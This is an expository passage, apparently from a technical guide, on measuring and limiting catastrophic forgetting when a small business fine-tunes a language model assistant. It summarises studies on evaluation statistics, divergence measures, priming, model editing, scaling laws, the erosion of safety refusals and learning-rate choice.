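Treating related questions as independent also makes the standard error too small. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. If the shop translates 100 questions into ten languages, it has far fewer than 1,000 independent questions.

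Anyone who runs 20 separate tests at the usual 5% level should expect about one to show a "significant" change by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software that runs paired tests on a table of item-by-item results and can correct for the number of comparisons. In a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after such a correction.

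### Measures that need no answer key

The shop can measure the loss on ordinary text before and after fine-tuning to detect changes too small to alter any test answer. The original pretraining data is rarely available, so the shop has to use similar web pages, books and code instead. *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024) measures backward transfer this way, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Perplexity on earlier subjects never improved when similar subjects followed one another during training, but it sometimes improved when the order was random.

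Average loss has the same weakness as average accuracy: changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the starting model gives two tokens a probability of 0.4 each, for a loss of 0.92 on both. If fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the losses become 1.61 and 0.22, and the average is still 0.92. Dutta and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation in compressed models. Loss on web text is also a poor guide to whether an assistant still follows instructions, since web pages contain few instructions.

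KL divergence avoids the cancellation, because a change in either direction adds to it. Both models have to score the same text. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, the starting model and the trained one each answer every test prompt, and then both compute token probabilities for all the saved answers. A large divergence on the shop's own refund conversations may only mean that the model has learned its new task, so French and arithmetic prompts are better for finding side effects.

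It is hard to tell from a KL divergence how many of a model's answers have changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies and counted how often the most probable next token changed. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, predicted this rate almost directly, with a median ratio of 1.05 between the two. For KL, the conversion varied fourfold across models and texts, partly because KL is averaged over positions. A mean of 0.01 nats over 100 tokens could come from 0.01 at every position, which could change the top token wherever the leading candidates are nearly tied, or from 1 nat at a single position, which can change only one. A KL of 0.01 on code is therefore not equivalent to 0.01 on French prose. Felicio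 didn't test fine-tuned models, but the point about averaging applies to them too.

The argument in *TMS* (2026) implies that the expected score on a test marked from 0 to 1 changes by at most √(2 · KL), where KL is measured over whole answers. This bound is weak because a divergence of 0.01 nats per answer still allows a change of 0.14, and token-level divergences add up over a long answer. In experiments, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that forward KL on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that the correlation was often negative on one of its two datasets.

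Another option is to compare two models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes an input. A common way to do this is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses the same inputs for both models. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two patterns of similarity. A value of 1 means the patterns match up to overall scale.

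*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied CKA to CLIP, which matches images with text. It recommends computing CKA on a few hundred unlabelled images after the first epoch, as an early sign of which runs will forget most. The size of the weight change was a less reliable sign. On one dataset, among runs with nearly the best accuracy on the new task, the run with the smallest weight change retained only 23.0% of the old performance, although 86.2% was attainable. These findings are correlational and come from one family of image models. In *RL's Razor*, representation change was a poor general predictor of forgetting because the link between the two differed across training methods. A change in CKA is a reason to test the model's abilities more closely, but it can't show which ability has declined or whether later layers have compensated.

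### What multiple-choice tests leave out

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice because a program can mark them easily. The score often depends on a single token, such as the letter B, or on which option has the highest probability under the model, so the model never has to write a good answer itself. When the shop's assistant writes a 200-token reply in French, each token depends on those before it. If fine-tuning changes one token choice in a hundred, most single-letter answers stay the same, but the average reply contains two changed choices, and an early one can alter everything after it.

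Dutta and colleagues found such a gap in compressed models. Those with stable multiple-choice accuracy did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, as judged by both the researchers and an AI. On GSM8K, where the model has to work through school mathematics problems, 12–30% of the answers switched between right and wrong under two of the compression schemes. Fine-tuning on a few dozen examples may open the same gap, though their results don't test this. The shop can easily check by having the assistant answer its French questions before and after fine-tuning, then asking a French speaker to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which.

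Written answers are harder to mark because a program usually has to find the final answer in the text first. Harmon and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to finish with a line such as "Answer: B", since an asterisk, a lower-case letter or a trailing space could stop the standard software from recognizing the answer. Some models trained on code stored the correct answer in a variable and printed the variable. Others gave the number when the options were numbers and the question asked for a letter. The program marked these answers wrong, so they counted as forgetting if the starting model had used the expected format.

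The shop's assistant could fail in the same way if it adds a polite closing question after its answer and the program reads only the last line. Harmon and colleagues reduced such errors by having a second language model read each response and extract the answer. This mainly corrected outliers, especially one mathematics model that had seemed to forget a great deal, and left the general trends unchanged. The worked examples in the prompts made a bigger difference. Without them, the code-trained models appeared to have forgotten much more. The shop can start by reading the answers behind the 40 losses on its 1,000-item test, which takes less than an hour.

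### Refusals and safety scores

The starting model's developer probably trained it to decline certain harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken this ability, like any other earlier ability, even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how reliably one can measure this effect. They fine-tuned two small open models on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They used LoRA, which trains a small added correction instead of the original weights, and 14,624 examples per run, about 300 times as many as the shop has. They trained for five epochs and repeated each run with five random seeds.

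They then gave every model the 440 unsafe requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and recorded the share it fulfilled. The share rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Even a single model's score changed when they repeated the test at a temperature of 0.7, and the fine-tuned models' scores varied more than the starting models' did. One fine-tuned model refused a request on one attempt and complied with it on another.

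A single before-and-after comparison can therefore establish a large change in refusals but not a small one. If the shop tries a protective method and the share of fulfilled requests falls from 80% to 75%, changing the seed alone might have produced the same drop. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs despite the extra compute, and tests at every temperature that users can choose. With 48 examples, each run takes only 18 steps, so repeating it takes little compute. Testing several seeds would also help with French and arithmetic, because the confidence interval from one pair of models doesn't cover the differences between training runs.

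The marking adds uncertainty too, because a language model classified each response as fulfilling the request or not, and its verdicts did not always match human judgement. The verdicts also covered only whether the tested model had complied, not how harmful its response was. In one case, a small model answered a request for insults with a harmless remark about the economy, and the marking model counted the request as fulfilled.

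The shop should also test whether the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark and be useless to customers. Thede and colleagues therefore test willingness to answer on both harmless and unsafe requests. The shop's harmless set could include ordinary questions about refunds, medicines or kitchen knives that the starting model answered.

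## How much is lost when the dataset is small

In the closest published match to the shop's run, the model lost little of its earlier capability. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, trained all 780 million weights of a language model to correct what appear to be 46 errors, one after another, and its score on old tasks fell by 3.3%. In other runs on small datasets, the loss has ranged from a fraction of a percent to nearly all of one ability, and the number of examples explains only part of that range.

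### What a single text can do

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one odd text at a time. Another model had written 1,320 of these texts, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. One was a rambling passage about hurricanes that ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

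Sun and colleagues put the odd text in 20 consecutive batches, each with seven ordinary instruction-tuning examples. They used a learning rate of 5e-5 and apparently trained all the weights. They started afresh for each text and used models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

After training on the hurricane text, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water by writing that it was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion. It also used the word for sand and for human skin. Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. They measure it on prompts that share the keyword's theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", by comparing the keyword's probability before and after training:

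priming score = average over the prompts of P after(keyword) / P before(keyword)

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 for sand and from 0.0001 to 0.002 for water. The ratios are 100 and 20, so the score is their average, 60. Even for water, the model would write the word only once in 500 answers. A high score therefore doesn't always mean a visible fault, although Sun and colleagues confirmed that the keyword appeared more often in sampled text when scores were higher.

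They compared eight measurements taken before training to see which best predicted priming. The most reliable was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its place in the odd text before training. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and caused very little when it was above. This held in all three model families. The pattern was already clear after a model had seen the text three times, once every 20 batches. The effect was much weaker on prompts about a different theme, such as countries after a text about a colour.

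In the linear model with two weights, a larger error on the new example likewise caused a larger shift elsewhere. That can't be the whole explanation, because over the first five steps, priming grew together with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but the two were not linked in Llama and Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

Sun and colleagues found two remedies. One is to rewrite the text so that related words lead up to the surprising one. For example, a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion can be rewritten to describe a bright red-orange colour before naming it. For the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original claim. The other remedy is to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. In PaLM 2, this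 cut priming by a median of 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Undoing only 4% helped slightly. Gemma and Llama gave similar results, but Sun and colleagues can't explain why this method works.

Before training, the shop could run the starting model once over its 48 replies to find words whose probability falls below the 0.001 threshold, and staff could rewrite those sentences. If the replies call store credit "petals", for example, the starting model probably gives that word a very low probability, and the tuned assistant might start offering petals in unrelated conversations. This is an extrapolation, because the shop's batches would contain no ordinary examples to dilute the odd ones. When Sun and colleagues inserted two texts on different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did alone, so each of the shop's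 replies might well cause its own small side effect.

### Correcting one error, then 46

Jin and Ren counted how many old answers a model loses, which priming doesn't show. They used two instruction-tuned models, BART0-Large with 400 million weights and FLAN-T5-Large with 780 million, and collected questions that each model got wrong. They trained all of a model's weights on one of these questions and its correct answer for 30 steps, then tested the model on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks that had been part of its earlier training. They repeated this for many errors, starting from the original model each time, and also corrected a series of errors in the same model without resetting it.

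| Starting model | Errors corrected | Learning rate | Relative drop in score on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART0-Large | one | 1e-5 | 8.0% |
| BART0-Large | a series | 1e-6 | 9.3% |
| FLAN-T5-Large | one | 1e-4 | 0.15% |
| FLAN-T5-Large | a series | 1e-5 | 3.3% |

Jin and Ren say each series contains an eighth of the available errors. The success rates they report for FLAN-T5-Large are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests a series of 46 errors, almost exactly the size of the shop's dataset.

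The choice of starting model mattered more than the number of examples. After one correction, BART0 lost over 50 times as much earlier capability as FLAN-T5, even though its learning rate was a tenth of FLAN-T5's. Jin and Ren had tuned the learning rates to make the corrections succeed, not to preserve old answers, so BART0 might have lost less with a lower learning rate.

One of their examples shows how a correction can change an unrelated answer. After FLAN-T5 was corrected on a question about research methods in public relations, it no longer labelled two questions about losing weight quickly as duplicates. The correction strongly lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates" as answers to the public-relations question, where neither was likely to be chosen. About a tenth of that change carried over to the weight-loss question, where "duplicates" had scored only slightly higher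 than "not" (−2.23 against −2.30). The score of "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and that of "not" by 0.26, which reversed their order.

The shop's loss may be smaller than 3.3%, because its run takes 18 steps at the same learning rate, while 46 errors at 30 steps each take 1,380. But the shop's replies are much longer than an answer to a multiple-choice question, so each step trains the model on more new text. The old tasks also had short answers, so their scores can miss damage to longer writing.

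### Editing single facts

Model-editing researchers try to change individual facts in a model, such as the name of a president, without changing anything else. They have long dismissed plain fine-tuning as too destructive. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the damage to how earlier studies ran the fine-tuning. Those studies trained on one fact until the model had memorised it and then moved on to the next, as McCloskey and Cohen had done with their two blocks of sums.

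Yang and colleagues compared training fact by fact with ordinary epochs, using 1,000 facts and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The model's average score on five general tests was 57.3 before editing. After training fact by fact, it had learned 75.3% of the facts and its general score had fallen to 28.3. After ordinary epochs, still with one fact per batch, it had learned 99.7% of the facts and its general score was 39.3. Larger batches then recovered much of the remaining loss.

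Yang and colleagues trained a single well-chosen weight matrix, using epochs and larger batches. The model learned 99.0% of 3,000 facts, and its general score was almost unchanged at 57.0. They also tried training all the weights but abandoned this because it performed poorly and disrupted the model's general abilities, so their success with one matrix doesn't carry over to training all of them.

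The comparison suggests that Jin and Ren's 3.3% overstates the shop's loss, because they also corrected errors one at a time, while the shop's run mixes its replies together and trains on the full set three times.

A small loss of earlier capability can also mean that the model has learned little. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared targeted editing with a constrained form of fine-tuning, in models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. When both methods were held to about the same low level of damage to other abilities, the fine-tuned models were much less likely than the edited ones to apply a new fact when a question was reworded. Before the shop takes good French as a sign of success, it should check that its assistant explains the refund policy correctly to customers who phrase the question in new ways.

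### About a thousand examples

Harmon and colleagues provide the broadest measurements at around a thousand examples. They tested s1.1 and LIMO, which are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models further trained on small sets of worked solutions to hard problems. They also tested models trained on much larger reasoning datasets. The table gives their item counts, corrected for guessing, as a percentage of all test items. "Ceiling" is the most that the starting model could have forgotten.

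| Model after training | Dataset | Forgotten | Newly right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7 billion weights | small | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
| s1.1, 14 billion | small | 5.3 | 7.2 | 71.3 |
| s1.1, 32 billion | small | 3.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
| LIMO, 32 billion | small | 2.6 | 6.2 | 74.3 |
| LIMO v2, 32 billion | small | 3.0 | 5.8 | 74.3 |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | large | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.1 |
| OpenThinker, 7 billion | large | 12.6 | 7.7 | 62.0 |
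| Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7 billion | large | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| OpenThinker2, 32 billion | large | 2.9 | 5.3 | 74.3 |

All five models trained on small datasets gained more items than they lost. Harmon and colleagues describe both the gains and the losses as low, and attribute this to the small amount of training, which leaves most of the model's earlier knowledge intact. The smallest s1.1 model lost about an eighth of its earlier knowledge, and LIMO lost about one twenty-ninth.

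Some of this is noise because the correction for guessing is too weak. Harmon and colleagues also tested INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that they believe was largely unchanged by its further training. They measured 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% newly right. If that is roughly the noise level for a model of this size, about half of LIMO's 2.6% may be noise.

Losses in some categories were larger than the average. After training on hard reasoning problems, the smallest s1.1 model forgot 12.1% of the items in a category called "culture", more than a quarter of what it could have lost, and gained only 5.7%. This category combines questions on sports with film recommendations, which have little to do with the training problems.

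Among the models with 7 billion weights, those trained on large datasets forgot more than s1.1, but the amount they forgot ranged from 8.4% to 17.7%. At 32 billion weights, OpenThinker2 forgot less than s1.1 despite its much larger dataset. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for large datasets. They compared finished public models instead of training their own, so the learning rate, number of epochs and content of the data could all have differed between models.

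The low figures are encouraging but indirect evidence for the shop. A thousand long solutions contain far more text than 48 replies, so on quantity alone the shop should lose less capability. But the s1.1 and LIMO developers were trying to improve reasoning, which many of the tests also use, and customer-service replies are less likely to bring such gains.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much larger losses, with supervised fine-tuning lowering general-capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. Its tests included following instructions and understanding several languages, whereas Harmon and colleagues mostly tested knowledge and reasoning with multiple-choice questions. In one benchmark, each mathematics problem comes with a condition on the answer, such as writing only in lower-case letters. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct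 solutions from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the conditions.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage some abilities much more than others. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, Mai (2025) used a form of LoRA to train a Llama 3.2 model with about 1 billion weights on 2,000 general instruction examples. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 33.5% to 3.7%, while its score on a test of common sense stayed at about 61%. Its computer science score fell by 13 points, but the standard error of that fall is about 7 points, so it could be chance. The experiment is weak evidence about fine-tuning all the weights, because it was run only once and didn't train all of them.

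### From 300,000 tokens to 30 million

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the amount of fine-tuning data in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned all the weights on text from 12 domains, including program code from GitHub. The fine-tuning datasets held from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They measured forgetting directly as the rise in loss on the original pretraining data.

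In every run they took the model from the point where its loss on held-out text from the new domain was lowest, just before overfitting set in. A formula with five fitted constants describes the results for each domain:

loss after = loss before + A · Dᵝ / ((1 + B · p) · N)ᵅ + E

Here D is the number of distinct tokens in the new dataset, N is the number of weights in the model, and p is the share of pretraining data mixed into the run. For GitHub, A is 85, B is 1,512, E is 0.05, α is 0.61 and β is 0.33.

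When the smallest model is fine-tuned on 30 million tokens with no pretraining data, Dᵝ is about 293 and Nᵅ is about 44,000. The middle term is 85 × 293 / 44,000 = 0.57, and adding E gives a rise of 0.62. With 300,000 tokens, the rise is 0.17. For the largest model, the rise is 0.12 with 30 million tokens and 0.07 with 300,000.

A rise of 0.62 in loss multiplies perplexity by 1.86, so the probability the model gives the correct next token falls to about 54% of what it was, on a geometric average. A rise of 0.07 lowers that probability by about 7%.

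Multiplying the amount of data by 100 multiplies the middle term by only 4.6, because β is well below 1. Bethune and colleagues explain that a larger dataset lets training continue for longer before overfitting, so the weights drift further from their starting values. In their runs, more data led to more forgetting largely because training ran for more steps. A developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs also takes more steps on a larger dataset, but can stop at any point.

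### Why the formula doesn't reach 48 replies

If the shop's 48 examples average 520 tokens, including the customer's message, they total about 25,000 tokens. For that amount of data, the GitHub formula gives a rise of 0.10 for the smallest model and 0.06 for the largest. But the formula includes a constant, E, which gives a rise of 0.05 for both models even with no data, so E accounts for nearly nine tenths of the largest model's predicted rise.

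Bethune and colleagues attribute the constant, E, to the learning rate. They had lowered the rate to a hundredth of its peak towards the end of pretraining, which improves the final loss, and then fine-tuned at a thirtieth of the peak, more than three times as high. Raising the rate again undoes some of that improvement, even if the run uses only pretraining data. This explains why E is almost the same, 0.05 or 0.06, in all 12 domains. A run with a lower rate would presumably have a smaller constant, and 18 steps may be too few for the loss to rise by the full constant.

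The formula also isn't precise enough for small effects. Its average error for GitHub is 0.51% of the total loss, or about 0.015 on a total loss of 3. That is as large as the whole middle term for the largest model with 300,000 tokens. Bethune and colleagues tested extrapolation only upwards, and found that constants fitted to smaller models and datasets predicted the results for larger ones well. Training on the shop's 25,000 tokens would also be a different kind of run, because the entire dataset would not fill one batch for their smallest model, which held 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

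When pretraining data makes up 1% of the mixture (p = 0.01), the factor 1 + B · p is about 16 for GitHub, so the smallest model forgets as little as one with 16 times as many weights would without the added data. With 30 million tokens of code, its predicted rise in loss falls from 0.62 to 0.15. The added data had almost no effect on how well the models learned the new domain, and sometimes helped slightly.

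One percent was still a lot of text in those runs. In one, the model had trained on about 600,000 pretraining tokens by the time its loss on the new domain was lowest. The shop's three epochs total 144 replies, counting repeats, and 1% of that is one or two examples. Bethune and colleagues found that short runs on small datasets needed only a few distinct pretraining tokens, but they didn't test a run as short as the shop's.

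### How far the new data is from the old

With the published constants, the formula predicts very different rises in pretraining loss for different kinds of text. DM Mathematics, a collection of mathematics problems, differs a lot from the web pages on which Bethune and colleagues pretrained their models, while English Wikipedia is more similar to them. The table gives the predicted rises when no pretraining data is added. The figures are approximate because the constants are rounded.

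| New data | 41 million weights, 300,000 tokens | 41 million weights, 30 million tokens | 1.27 billion weights, 300,000 tokens | 1.27 billion weights, 30 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| GitHub | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The smallest model loses more of its earlier capability when fine-tuned on 300,000 tokens of mathematics problems than on 30 million tokens of Wikipedia. The kind of data can therefore matter more than a hundredfold difference in quantity. The gap between the two kinds of data is narrower in the largest model, and at 300,000 tokens it nearly disappears.

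Harmon and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. The OpenThinker models, trained on a mix of subjects, lost less earlier capability than the Nemotron models, which were trained mostly on code. Part of that difference is due to answers in the wrong format.

Customer-service replies are ordinary prose, and a general assistant was probably trained on many like them, so the shop's data should be closer to Wikipedia than to mathematics problems. House jargon and rigid templates would move it closer to the mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues' threshold can be used to find individual words to which the starting model assigns low probability.

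### Whether larger models forget less

Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less in every domain. They suggest that a small model has to reuse some of the capacity it used for old text to learn the new text. In one domain, their smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining.

The comparison also varied training settings along with model size. The three smaller models were pretrained at a peak learning rate of 1e-3, and the two larger ones at 3e-4. Since the fine-tuning rate was a thirtieth of that peak, the smallest model was fine-tuned at about 3.3e-5 and the largest at 1e-5. The largest model also used bigger batches. Some of the difference between 0.62 and 0.12 may therefore be due to these settings rather than to size.

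Harmon and colleagues cite an older study by Luo and colleagues that found the opposite. In models with 1 to 7 billion weights, forgetting worsened as size increased, with a drop of about 10% on MMLU. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their models on several tasks in succession, which the shop doesn't plan to do.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a larger model usually knows more and so has more to lose. Harmon and colleagues' own figures for Qwen2.5 models with continued pretraining on code show how much depends on the choice of measure:

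| Weights | Forgotten (% of items) | Ceiling (% of items) | Share of the ceiling forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 50.9 | 13% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 60.4 | 13% |
| 14 billion | 8.0 | 71.8 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 6.4 | 74.6 | 9% |

Among models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more items, which looks like Luo and colleagues' result. But they forgot a smaller share of their earlier knowledge, so the same data could support the conclusion that larger models forget more or that they forget less.

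The s1.1 models are a better guide for the shop because they were fine-tuned from assistants on small datasets. Their forgetting fell from 7.7% of the items at 7 billion weights to 3.9% at 32 billion, even though the ceiling rose. This evidence favours the larger model, at least in this range, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because larger models also tend to have had more pretraining.

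*HyperRepair* (2026), citing a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, reports that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so the same fine-tuning step does more damage. Bethune and colleagues couldn't have isolated this effect, because they pretrained every model on about 100 tokens per weight. Many current open models were pretrained on far more. If the shop is choosing between two models of the same size, it can't assume that the one with more pretraining will keep more of its French. Since a run takes only 18 steps, it can fine-tune both and compare them.

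## Setting the learning rate, batch size and number of passes

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data can teach a model the new task about equally well but cause very different amounts of forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant with 7 billion weights, to pick the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs. The two runs in this table used the same 4,046 examples for two epochs and differed only in learning rate and batch size. The scores are percentages averaged over three seeds, and "old tasks" is the mean of six tests.

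| Model | Tool use | Old tasks | Following instructions | Programming | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Rate 1e-5, batch size 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| Rate 5e-5, batch size 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 |

The model trained at the lower learning rate scored 1.03 points less on tool use, a difference of one question in a test of 97, but retained 9.27 points more on the old tasks. A developer who picked the run with the best tool-use score would have chosen the higher rate and lost far more of the model's earlier capability.

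The run with the lower learning rate took more steps, about 506 with batches of 16, against 127 for the other run with batches of 64. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives 0.005 and 0.006 respectively, so the weights could have moved nearly as far in both runs if every step had pointed in the same direction.

Joshi and colleagues also compared settings on two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. At the high learning rates from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, scores on old tasks fell by 21 to 33 points. With lower rates and smaller batches, the largest fall was 3.9 points. These lower settings also produced the larger gain when the new task was general knowledge, 12.1 points instead of 9.3 on the bigger model. But they reduced the gain in following instructions by 1.6 points on the small model and 4.4 on the bigger one.

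These pairs show only that good settings exist, because Joshi and colleagues chose the gentler ones for how much earlier capability they preserved. A developer has to find such settings without knowing in advance which ones will work.

### A sweep over 21 settings

One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with every combination of seven learning rates, from 5e-6 to 1e-4, and three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64). Each run lasted two epochs and was repeated with three seeds. The new tasks were chemistry questions, tool use and multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam.

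They measured retention on nine abilities: programming, following instructions, factual accuracy, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, and judging which requests to refuse. To choose between settings they used a joint score:

joint score = new-task gain + change in the average score on old abilities

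They chose the settings on one set of questions and reported results on another, except for tool use, which had only 97 questions, too few to divide. The best joint score always came with a batch size of 16.

| New task | Training examples | Chosen learning rate | New-task gain (points) | Loss on old abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2,674 | 3e-5 | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Tool use | 4,046 | 2e-5 | 28.5 | 2.8 |
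| Bar exam | 1,501 | 5e-5 | 23.3 | 9.9 |

For chemistry, choosing settings by new-task gain alone would have added 2.2 points of gain and 7.1 points of loss. For the other two tasks, the settings would have been the same.

The bar exam was an exception to these good results. Even at the settings with the best joint score, plain fine-tuning lost 9.9 points on average. Mathematics fell by 19 points, instruction following by 23 and programming by 15, while general knowledge fell by only 0.2. Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers, lost 5.4 points on the same task. A larger model, with 14 billion weights, lost 5.3 points with plain fine-tuning.

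Joshi and colleagues don't explain why the legal task was harder, but they note that many of its test questions reword training questions, so part of the gain is recall. Memorising particular answers may take larger changes to the model than improving a skill it already has.

Most of the forgetting in the sweep showed up on tests that require a written answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

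### No single rate is low for every model

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025), Lin, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern at much lower learning rates. They fine-tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion weights on 10,100 medical calculation problems with worked solutions. At a rate of 5e-6, the models averaged 55.8% on medical problems and 38.1% on general tests of instruction-following, school mathematics and programming. At 1e-6, they averaged 53.4% and 69.2%, which is 2.4 points lower on the medical problems and 31 points higher on the general tests. One of the three, Gemma 3, scored higher on both at the lower rate.

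The damaging rate here, 5e-6, is the lowest in Joshi and colleagues' sweep. In that sweep, rates four to six times as high did little harm on two of the three tasks. The models and datasets differed, and the number formats may have too, which affects how many small weight updates are lost to rounding. The shop can't copy a safe rate from a paper and has to test several on its own model.

The right learning rate also depends on what the training answers contain. Lin and colleagues also trained models to judge how well products match shoppers' searches, using 49,000 examples. When the answers contained only a label, a learning rate of 5e-6 gave about as good a trade-off as 1e-6. They attribute this to a label giving the model fewer improbable tokens to learn than a written chain of reasoning. In their theory, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of improbable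 tokens per example, so quadrupling s halves the safe step. By this reasoning, replies full of in-house jargon would need a lower learning rate than replies in ordinary English.

The theory also gives an upper limit on forgetting for a fixed improvement G on the new data:

rise in loss on old data ≤ k₁ · G + k₂ · G² · λ

Here λ is the size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the limit never reaches zero. This fits what Lin and colleagues found in their experiments, where low learning rates did not remove all the forgetting and sometimes noticeably reduced the gain from fine-tuning. They propose giving improbable tokens less weight in the loss, but offer no rule for finding the best learning rate.

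### Why larger steps forget more

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with about 1 billion weights, on a large collection of dialogues. They used a range of constant learning rates and tested the models' general abilities during training. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of those abilities. Since the models being compared had fitted the dialogues equally well, the lower-rate models did not forget less simply because they had learned less. The models had reached different weights at the same loss.

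Rofin and colleagues then compared the internal representations of the starting model and the fine-tuned model. They gave both models the same text, found the main directions in which each model's representations varied, and calculated the average angle between the two sets of directions. The angle is zero when the directions match. At equal training loss, the average angle was larger for higher learning rates.

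To find out why, they examined the first 100 updates of a run. For each update, they moved the weights by several fractions of the full step and measured the loss and the angle each time. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, because the slope given by the gradient flattens along the way. The last part of a large step therefore turns the representations about as much as the first part but reduces the loss less.

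Suppose a full step turns the representations by 4 units and lowers the loss by 0.03, while a half step turns them by 2 units and lowers the loss by 0.02. Two full steps lower the loss by 0.06 and turn the representations by 8 units. Three half steps lower the loss by the same amount with only 6 units of turning, so the representations drift less, but the run takes one more step.

Most of the effect arose in the first steps, when the angle grew fastest and higher learning rates began to produce larger angles than lower ones. The shop's 18 steps all fall within this early phase, but Rofin and colleagues used far more data, so it is unclear how much the representations in the shop's model would turn.

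The starting model matters for the same reason. Researchers call a model sharp when the slope of its loss changes quickly as the weights move. In a sharp model, a step of a given size easily goes too far. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining at the same learning rate, the later checkpoints were sharper and drifted more, much as if the learning rate had been higher.

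Rofin and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the common practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, sharpness stayed flat while the pretraining rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate was lowered. Drift and forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This would help explain Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can make a model more fragile. However, the evidence is correlational, because Rofin and colleagues did not pretrain the same model with and without the decrease.

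They advise using the smallest learning rate that doesn't reduce performance on the new task. But they measured how well the models fitted the training dialogues, not how well the models answered new ones, so their results can't show what that rate is.

### What a low rate costs

A run that takes small steps needs more of them or learns less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this drawback to be severe. In separate tasks, models had to learn facts about 200 invented authors from thousands of questions and answers, answer chemistry questions, and follow instructions in Galician, a language they had seen little of.

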